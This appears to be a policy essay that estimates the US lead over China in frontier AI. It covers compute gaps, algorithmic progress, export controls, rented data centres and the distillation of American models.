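Numbers may matter even more as AI improves. At RAND, Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that American forces use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, decisions by junior commanders and resilience to cyberattack. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes one of the RAND scenarios, in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller swarm of better ones. The scenario relies on a model from the time of the First World War. In the best-known model of that period, Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number:

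100 drones, each four times as effective: 4 × 100² = 40,000

200 ordinary drones: 1 × 200² = 40,000

A force with twice as many units can match one whose units are four times as effective. A country with slightly worse AI and much larger factories could therefore match its rival. Deception also helps the side that is hiding, which supports Fearon's case for decoys.

In *From Data to Victory*, published in a journal of the American military, Goldman and Grossman (2026) call the rush to deploy AI "the wrong race". They think advantage will come from collecting better data, building models from it and getting those models into military systems. A few months' lead in general-purpose models helps with only part of that work.

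### How fast AI would have to move

Aschenbrenner's comparison with Iraq gives a rough test of how fast progress must be for months to matter:

technological gap = lead in AI × speed of military progress compared with today

The speed has to be that of the whole process, including production and training. The first row below uses the earlier example in which AI makes only design ten times faster.

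| Speed of the whole process | Gap from a six-month lead | Gap from a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times today's | About 8 months | Almost 3 years |
| 10 times | 5 years | 20 years |
| 50 times | 25 years | 100 years |

Aschenbrenner forecasts a century's weapons development in under a decade, which implies somewhat more than ten times the ordinary speed. At ten times, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary development, a gap like the one in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would equal five years, which is useful but far from decisive. For six months to equal 20 to 30 years, the whole process would have to run 40 to 60 times faster than today.

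In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. They were judging technology in general, but armed forces are slow to buy and absorb it. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that drastic steps such as nationalising laboratories lose much of their justification if AGI is a decade away. That point still holds, although many of his examples of what AI couldn't do are now out of date.

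In cyber operations, a lead of months could matter even at today's speeds. A state that found serious flaws in its rival's military networks could use them within weeks, and the advantage would last until the rival repaired the damage. To gain lasting dominance, the attacker would need conventional forces ready to act before the repairs were finished.

Against a nuclear-armed rival, even a gap like the one with Iraq would not be enough unless the leader could find and destroy nearly every weapon the rival might use to strike back. In Pimpale's scenario, doing so requires fleets of satellites, interceptors and underwater drones. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its own radar constellation until 2028, and Pimpale expects the danger to nuclear forces only by the mid-2030s. A lead of months would be decisive here only if AI also cut the time needed to build and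 deploy this hardware from years to weeks, and if the rival failed to notice or respond.

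## How much lead extra compute buys

When the American lead over China is only months long, a policy that lengthens or shortens it by a few months matters a good deal. The number of months that doubling American compute would add depends on how fast China's compute and methods improve.

### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance as a function of the money its developer spends on training:

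performance = A(H(money))

H gives the number of operations the money buys, which depends on the chips. A gives the performance those operations produce, which depends on the developer's methods. Both improve over time.

One result is the access effect: a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. The other result is the performance effect: each year the same money buys a better model for every developer, including the one that spends the most.

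Suppose a certain capability costs $10 billion to reach today and the cost falls tenfold a year. Three developers spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million on each new model. The largest reaches the capability after one year, the middle one after two and the smallest after four. The largest stays ahead as the capability spreads, because by the time the middle developer reaches it, the largest can train a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start.

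In practice, leading AI developers can extend their lead. Pilz and colleagues point out that these developers have raised their spending faster than others and have become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. When leaders keep a method secret, other developers have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows the method or discover it themselves.

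### Ceilings on useful performance

A big spender's advantage shrinks when there is little left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which larger budgets barely improved accuracy and cheaper programs caught up. The advantage can also shrink because further improvement has no practical use. For example, recognising rarer words doesn't help a device that obeys a fixed list of voice commands.

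Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models face something similar. They use a standard formula for how badly a model predicts text:

error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the error that remains however much compute is used. The paper compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on a model with one that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold a year. With these figures, the gap between their models' errors peaks after a little over three years and has fallen by more than half by the tenth year.

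In a later paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the same research group found that the conclusion depends on what one measures (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the follower's score eventually converges on the leader's on any measure with an upper limit, but that a gap remains on most measures without one. In their example, one software engineer checks the AI's code every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right, a share that can't exceed 100%. Another wants the AI to finish the longest possible task alone. The first engineer sees less and less difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, while the second keeps gaining from the expensive one.

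Some military uses of AI depend on whether a model passes a certain threshold, and others on whether it is ahead of an opponent's. Guiding a novice through making a biological weapon is of the first kind, and Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limits on a rival's chips can only delay the rival's model from passing that threshold. Finding software flaws before an opponent repairs them is of the second kind, and even a small advantage may decide who wins. A month of lead is therefore worth more in some fields than in others, and a formula for the length of the lead doesn't account for this difference.

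### A formula for the lead

If capability depends only on effective compute, a rival matches today's leader when its own effective compute has grown to the leader's present level. Let *gap* be the leader's effective compute divided by the rival's, and let *k* be the factor by which the rival's effective compute grows each year. After t years the rival has multiplied its effective compute by k^t, so it catches up when

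k^t = gap

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

lead in years = log(gap) / log(k)

where

gap = compute gap × efficiency gap

k = rival's yearly growth in compute × rival's yearly growth in efficiency

In this illustrative example, the leader has five times the rival's compute and methods twice as efficient, so the gap is 10. The rival's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its efficiency threefold, so k is 7.5. The lead is log(10) / log(7.5), or 1.14 years (about 13.7 months). The table shows how each policy would change it.

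| Change from the illustrative case | Number that changes | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.7 months |
| Buildout: the leader doubles its compute | Compute gap rises from 5 to 10 | 17.8 months |
| Export controls: the rival's compute grows half as fast | Rival's compute growth falls from 2.5 to 1.25 | 20.9 months |
| Poor security: the leader's better methods leak | Efficiency gap falls from 2 to 1 | 9.6 months |
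| Open research: published discoveries speed up everyone | Rival's efficiency growth rises from 3 to 4 | 12.0 months |
| Power shortage: all the leader's new sites open six months late | Compute gap falls from 5 to 3.2 | 11.0 months |

The last row assumes that the leader's compute also grows 2.5-fold a year.

Doubling the leader's compute adds a one-time 4.1 months to its lead. A second doubling adds another 4.1 months but takes twice as many chips as the first. To keep the extra months, the leader has to stay at twice the compute it would otherwise have reached, so it also has to buy twice as many chips in later years.

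If the twofold advantage in methods leaked, the lead would shrink by the same 4.1 months, so one serious leak could cancel a doubling of the country's compute. Good security can also slow the rival's later progress. If secrecy cut the rival's efficiency growth from 3 to 2, the lead would rise to 17.2 months. Stolen model weights are a separate danger, because a rival that copies a finished model gains its capability at once, whatever the gap in compute.

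Unlike a buildout, export controls slow the rival's growth. In the example, they immediately add 7.2 months to the lead. If the leader's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the compute gap doubles every year and the lead grows by another 6.3 months each year.

Open research improves both countries' models, so it may be well worth funding, but it also lets the rival make the same progress in less time. Power supply affects the lead only by changing how much compute the leader has. A faster grid connection helps if finished chips are sitting idle for lack of electricity, but not if the chips are late.

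All of this assumes that both sides give the same share of their compute to frontier models and that the rival's compute grows steadily. It also assumes that a developer can use new compute immediately, although a large training run might take three months, during which the leader keeps improving its models. The formula measures when a rival gains a capability, but not how many copies of the model it can then run.

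### Current estimates of algorithmic progress

The efficiency growth in *k* is the least certain number. Published estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers count different things. The lowest comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds training data and model size fixed and so leaves out the gains from better data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) bases its estimate on the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which falls five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. That estimate reflects the efficiency of running models more than of training them.

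*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though results for three families of models range from no fall to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. He includes the later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks, and most other estimates largely miss these.

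*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, gives the highest figure. It tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. In principle this suits a follower, which can copy the most efficient known method, but the result depends on subjective weights for the different levels. Epoch AI warns that such trend lines are often based on only a few models, and that the method has produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

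The compute gap can reasonably be put at nine to one between the United States and China, or at about 3.5 to one between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart. China's growth rate is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and China's probably grew more slowly, because the American share of new compute has been rising. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, against 23 million from Nvidia. Huawei's output alone would bring China's capacity to 1.4 times the roughly 2 million H100 equivalents it had at the end of 2025. That is a low estimate because it leaves out other Chinese chips, imports, smuggling and rented computing, so the table assumes twofold growth. The table also assumes that both sides have equally good methods, since there is no reliable estimate of the efficiency gap.

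| Rival's yearly efficiency growth | Source | Lead with a 3.5-fold compute gap | Lead with a ninefold gap | Added by doubling the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 12.9 months | 22.7 months | 7.2 months |
| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 8.4 months | 14.7 months | 4.6 months |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6.0 months | 10.6 months | 3.3 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 5.0 months | 8.8 months | 2.8 months |
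| 60 | MIRI | 3.1 months | 5.5 months | 1.7 months |

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The compute gap between laboratories implies about the same lag if algorithmic efficiency grows three- to sixfold a year. This match is encouraging but a weak test, because a ninefold gap with faster progress fits almost as well. The last column is less sensitive to these assumptions. Doubling the leader's compute adds roughly three to five months to its lead, unless algorithmic progress is at one of the extremes.

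### What a doubling costs

OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Colossus 2 cost about $33,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, doubling OpenAI's compute would have cost about $57 billion. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the doubling would add 4.6 months of lead, at about $12 billion a month. The next doubling would add the same 4.6 months but cost about $113 billion. Newer chips provide the same computing power for less money, but anyone else who can buy them gets the same savings.

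Extra compute directly extends the lead only if it goes into better models. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Chips that serve users could still help indirectly if their revenue later pays for research.

The same arithmetic applies to chips that reach China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so China's total at the end of 2026, including Huawei's output, would be about 5.9 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.9 million. Doubling China's compute shortens the US lead by as many months as doubling US compute lengthens it. To offset the exports, the United States would have to double its own stock, which was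 already around 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

This is a strong argument for export controls over data-centre subsidies, at least if the lead is the only measure. The controls also limit Huawei. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

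### Methods that work better at scale

The formula multiplies compute by efficiency as if they grew independently, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on this. It attributes most of the measured efficiency gain from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

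In the experiments, according to Epoch AI, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same result in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 operations. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the saving would exceed 20,000-fold. But the largest experiments used only about 10^18 operations, so that last figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Better data may explain much of the progress instead. Ho notes that models have improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs.

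If efficiency does depend on scale, a developer with few chips gets less from a new method even when it knows how the method works. Export controls would then slow the rival in two ways, by limiting its chips and by reducing what it gains from new methods. In the illustrative case, if halving the rival's compute growth also cut its efficiency growth from 3 to 2, the lead would rise to 30 months instead of 20.9. A buildout would also be worth more than the simple formula implies.

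### Compute as a limit on AI research

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. One reason is that an idea may work in a small model and fail in a large one, so developers have to test it at scale.

Laboratories buy so much compute for experiments that it must be useful, but their spending doesn't show whether something else could replace it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If compute and researchers are substitutes, a laboratory short of chips can compensate by adding people, or AI systems that do their work. If they are complements, the extra researchers mostly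 wait for their experiments to run. Using the basic version of their model, they found that the two are substitutes. When they allowed for experiments needing more compute as frontier models grow, they found that the two are complements. It is hard to say which result is right from eleven years of data on four companies.

The answer matters most if AI takes over the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate when the process would speed up without more chips or people. They ask how much faster new discoveries come when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%:

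total effect = effect of past discoveries on new ones + (effect of efficiency on AI's capability × effect of that capability on research)

Progress accelerates if the total is above 1% and slows if it is below 1%, unless someone adds chips or researchers. In most industries the first term is well below 1% because the easy discoveries come first, so AI's contribution to research has to make up the difference.

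Cunningham and colleagues measure how close AI is to this point with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and rising. They call this a rough calculation, based on engineers' reports about their own work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives a more direct sign of change, reporting that contributors to OpenAI's Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

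*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more open to rapid acceleration. It cites estimates that doubling cumulative research effort would multiply efficiency by 2.3 to 3.7, depending on the field. Any figure above two means that fully automated research would accelerate. But the paper describes the evidence on compute as mixed, and these estimates may attribute to researchers some gains that came from larger training runs. Dividing work among millions of AI researchers and combining their results could slow progress further.

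Ho expects compute to be a strong limit, though he gives about a 15% chance to an acceleration as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. If he is right, the country with more chips will also discover methods faster, and both the buildout and export controls are worth more than the table suggests. If he is wrong, the first laboratory to automate its research could increase its lead with the chips it already has. Suppose automation let the leader improve its efficiency tenfold a year while its rival managed threefold, and both doubled their compute annually. The lead would grow by about eight months every year, even if the leader had no advantage in new chips. It would stop growing if the rival could obtain the new methods as fast as the leader found them.

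## How far behind China is and what lets it keep up

China's best AI models trail America's by roughly six to nine months, although the United States has seven to nine times as much compute. This is partly because, under the lead formula, even a large compute gap amounts to a modest number of months when methods improve quickly. Chinese developers also rely on American chips, answers from American models and published research. In late 2026 the US government and the leading American developers began to restrict access to the chips and the model answers.

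### Counting the gap in months

Epoch AI measures China's lag by counting the months between the release of the best Chinese model and that of the first American model that scored at least as well on its Capabilities Index. The index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark together with the ability of each model, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Over that period, the lag has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14.

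Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by only four months since January 2026. This is relevant to China because the best open-weight models in those months were Chinese, among them Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. But the short lag doesn't show that China had nearly caught up, because the gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. American scores rise in jumps, so a Chinese model can match what American models achieved four months ago and still be far below the newest one.

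The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 was 148 to 159 points, and its range for GPT-5.5, released the same week, was 155 to 166. A lag calculated from such scores could easily be wrong by a few months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that China was about eight months behind. The center runs its own tests, so developers can't choose which results to publish. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released its V4 model, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, estimated six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*. A month later, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months and the American advantage in compute at about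 seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

### Gaps in percent

China looks much closer when the gap is measured in percentages. Stanford HAI's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% in a ranking by user preference. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes the Index's researchers as writing that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead".

In this kind of ranking, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A model's rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

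chance that users prefer the leader = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

If the leader has a rating of 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, which means users would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing how often users are predicted to prefer the leader. Users also ask many questions that both models can answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of how the models compare on long or difficult work.

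Bloomberg Intelligence put China's AI gap with the US at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The drop followed the release of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which topped a ranking for coding by AI agents. By October the gap was around 3%, the lowest on record, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper.

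Two months later, another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 65 points and MiniMax-M4, the best Chinese model, 47. That is a gap of 18 points, or 28%, up from 4 points in January. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reported that no Chinese model was in the top ten.

Part of that change comes from a new version of the index, which gives 60% of its weight to non-public questions and 55% to complex agent tasks. Chinese models do worse on both research and software engineering. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, because the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

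Unpublished questions make a fairer test than public benchmarks, because developers can train a model on material that resembles a public benchmark, deliberately or not. In *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, gleech suggests that Chinese models may handle unfamiliar tasks less well, citing Yi, an older Chinese model that did worse on new questions.

### The gap at the end of 2026

On Epoch AI's index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness. It has since moved in both directions:

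| Date | US model | Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 142 | About 139 (DeepSeek-R1) | About 3 |
| November 2025 | 154 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 145 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 9 |
| July 2026 | 163 (Claude Fable 5) | 158 (Kimi K3) | 5 |
| November 2026 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 162 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 12 |

Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds results, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Epoch AI's November newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The score for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a discussion that Abu Baker (2026) started in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there noted that GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed that level on 23 April, exactly six months before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

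China is therefore about as many months behind as it has been on average since 2023. But its gap in points is the largest in the table because American models have recently improved faster, gaining about 12 points in under seven months compared with a trend of 14 points a year.

The same lag matters more when progress is faster. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4)). Kimi K3 looked level with American models on many benchmarks, but according to Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them*, the American advantage in coding agents is large and does not appear to be closing. The gap in task length helps to explain this difference.

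All these figures cover released models. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment from spring 2026, put the gap at under two months for released models and six months if Mythos, which Anthropic had been using internally since February, was included. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China also has unreleased models, so outsiders know little about their abilities.

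### Methods, talent and open publication

Chinese developers get strong results from relatively little compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored only about two points lower. The comparison with Grok 4 exaggerates Moonshot's efficiency, because OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of the training compute. But even GPT-5 used about 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking.

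Chinese AI developers have had to be efficient. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) combined. Export controls are part of the reason, but Brookings also points to Chinese start-ups' limited capital. Zhipu says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

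Chinese models are no longer clearly cheaper to use, though. Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4 scored 42 points at an average of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. According to Wang, many Chinese AI researchers also move to the United States for higher pay and more compute.

Open publication spreads good methods within China. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem reports that people in the industry said China can keep up because a company can start from the base model that DeepSeek publishes and put its own effort into the later stages of training. The company does not have to repeat the most expensive part of the work.

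American companies benefit too, as prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models, which Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Export controls on chips do not restrict this exchange, and the US government could not stop Chinese companies from learning from one another's published models.

### Chips made, bought and smuggled

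According to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026), China cannot make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, let alone for export. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and its chips are slower. In 2025 RAND calculated that a Chinese developer might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The larger cluster would use more electricity, and dividing the work among so many chips would be harder.

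This is a nuisance for a small training run but could be a serious obstacle for one on hundreds of thousands of chips, so RAND expected export controls to have more effect as training runs grew. RAND also argued that a chip shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier, and how many models they can train at once, before it stops the best company from producing a good model. This is one reason comparing the two countries' top models understates the difference between their AI industries.

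Foreign chips fill much of the shortfall. Smuggled chips alone provided about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, and the Nvidia H200 sales that the US now permits could add even more.

### Rented data centres and the rule of 19 November

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent computing power in a third country to use Nvidia chips without importing them. Chips used this way were decisive in the development of Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information cited in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026).

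The US Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November, largely in response to a scandal over Nvidia chips and the company Megaspeed, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires an export licence to supply advanced American chips to any data centre outside the United States that provides companies from China, or other countries under an arms embargo, with more computing power than about 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

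That limit allows ordinary business use but makes frontier training very slow. Running at 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than five months to repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model, with no time left for experiments. Companies could try to get around the limit, for example by renting a little computing power from each of many data centres. That would suit experiments better than one large training run, which needs fast links between its chips. The rule's effect will also depend on how many licences the department grants.

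Early signs suggest that the rule has reduced demand. Data centres in Asia are approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to a report linked in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and late November. Rental prices fall for other reasons too, so the drop is only weak evidence.

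The rule does not stop others from running Chinese models on American chips. Bresnick counts at least 16 companies outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. Chinese developers earn some revenue from this and gain users around the world. Publishing a model's weights therefore eases China's chip shortage, because foreign companies supply the compute to run it, but it doesn't give Chinese developers any extra compute for training.

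### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A developer sends the stronger model a large set of tasks, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already done the long trial-and-error training needed to solve such tasks.

In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents on distillation. The review, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the material.

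A project can need little data. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. In 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic version, in which they refined and scored responses from OpenAI models before training on them.

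Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but they do not instruct companies to distil American models. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

The largest published figures come from Anthropic. According to SCSP, the company attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to operators affiliated with Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some developers reach American models through "transfer stations", relay services that hide the user's identity. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

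The Alibaba exchanges ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy ordinary user makes. Anthropic therefore has to detect patterns across thousands of accounts and can't rely on blocking the heaviest users.

These are one company's allegations against its competitors, and even if the counts are right, they don't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores can't settle the matter. DeepSeek's R1 model came closest to the American frontier in January 2025, even though DeepSeek has by far the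 fewest exchanges on Anthropic's list. However, the list covers only Claude and only certain months.

Distillation is better suited to catching up than to overtaking. It can't reproduce everything the stronger model does. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

### What happens when the channels close

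The best evidence on how much these channels matter comes from November 2026, when American developers were improving their defences against distillation and the new chip rule took effect. People familiar with two Chinese companies described the results anonymously to Reuters, and The Business Times published the report.

Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but then moved the target to the end of the year. One source said the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation. The chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing, much smaller model.

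Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Cornelißen calculates that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027.

A longer interval does not translate directly into a longer lag. Suppose each new Moonshot model is six months behind the frontier on the day it comes out. It then falls further behind until the next one replaces it, so over time

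average lag = lag at release + half the interval between releases

If Moonshot releases a model every six months, and each is six months behind when it appears, its average lag is 6 + 3 = 9 months. With yearly releases, the average is 6 + 6 = 12 months. The lag would grow by more than three months if a lack of chips also made the models worse. China's overall lag would grow less than Moonshot's, because other Chinese companies release models in between.

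A three-month delay would be a large effect for a policy that costs the government so little, and American developers would gain about as much time by doubling their own compute. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from unnamed people at companies that might want to blame delays on something outside their control, and large models are often late for ordinary reasons. Moonshot's estimate also assumes a complete loss of access, while the rule still allows small rentals and licences.

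Chinese developers also switch to other American models when they lose access to some. Moonshot reportedly started distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). China's access to American capability therefore depends on the least protected good model on sale, even if one American company protects its own models.

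### Controls and Chinese self-sufficiency

Ding's objection that export controls push China to make its own chips has a commercial basis. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the revenue and practice it needs to improve. China also plans to spend nearly $300 billion on data centres, and the more foreign chips Washington withholds, the more of that money will go to Chinese chipmakers.

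The programme is large even by American standards, but China's main difficulty is chip supply rather than money. At Colossus 2's price of about $33,000 per H100-equivalent, $300 billion would buy about nine million H100-equivalents. Huawei would need about ten years to make that many at its 2026 rate. Until Chinese factories produce far more chips and high-bandwidth memory, China can fill the data centres quickly only with foreign chips.

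The controls are only part of the reason for the programme. China was already subsidising its AI supply chain in 2014, and the United States did not impose broad controls on AI chips until 2022. Beijing would probably have wanted its own chip industry anyway. The controls do change the behaviour of Chinese companies, many of which would otherwise have preferred Nvidia's faster chips and well-established software.

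If the next few years are decisive, the controls do much more good than harm, because China will probably still be short of chips. Over ten or fifteen years, the controls could help create a Chinese chip industry that Washington cannot restrict and that competes with American companies worldwide.

### If the United States slowed down

Most people who discuss the gap assume both countries will keep developing AI as fast as they can. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that it would be more useful to ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down to work on safety.

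They divide China's AI capabilities into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The second part arrives through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments (practice tasks for AI agents), espionage, researchers who return home, and the use of American models in Chinese research. If most Chinese progress is homegrown, it would continue during an American slowdown and close the gap. If most of it comes from the United States, it would slow down too, as long as American companies had blocked these channels.

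Epoch AI's index gives a sense of the difference this makes. The best Chinese score rose by about 17 points in the year to October 2026, and the gap in November was 12 points. If American progress stopped and the United States cut off its own contribution to Chinese progress,

years to catch up = 12 / (17 × homegrown share)

| Homegrown share of Chinese progress | Time to catch up | Points gained during a 90-day American wait |
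|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 months | 4.2 |
| 75% | 11 months | 3.1 |
| 50% | 17 months | 2.1 |
| 25% | 34 months | 1.0 |

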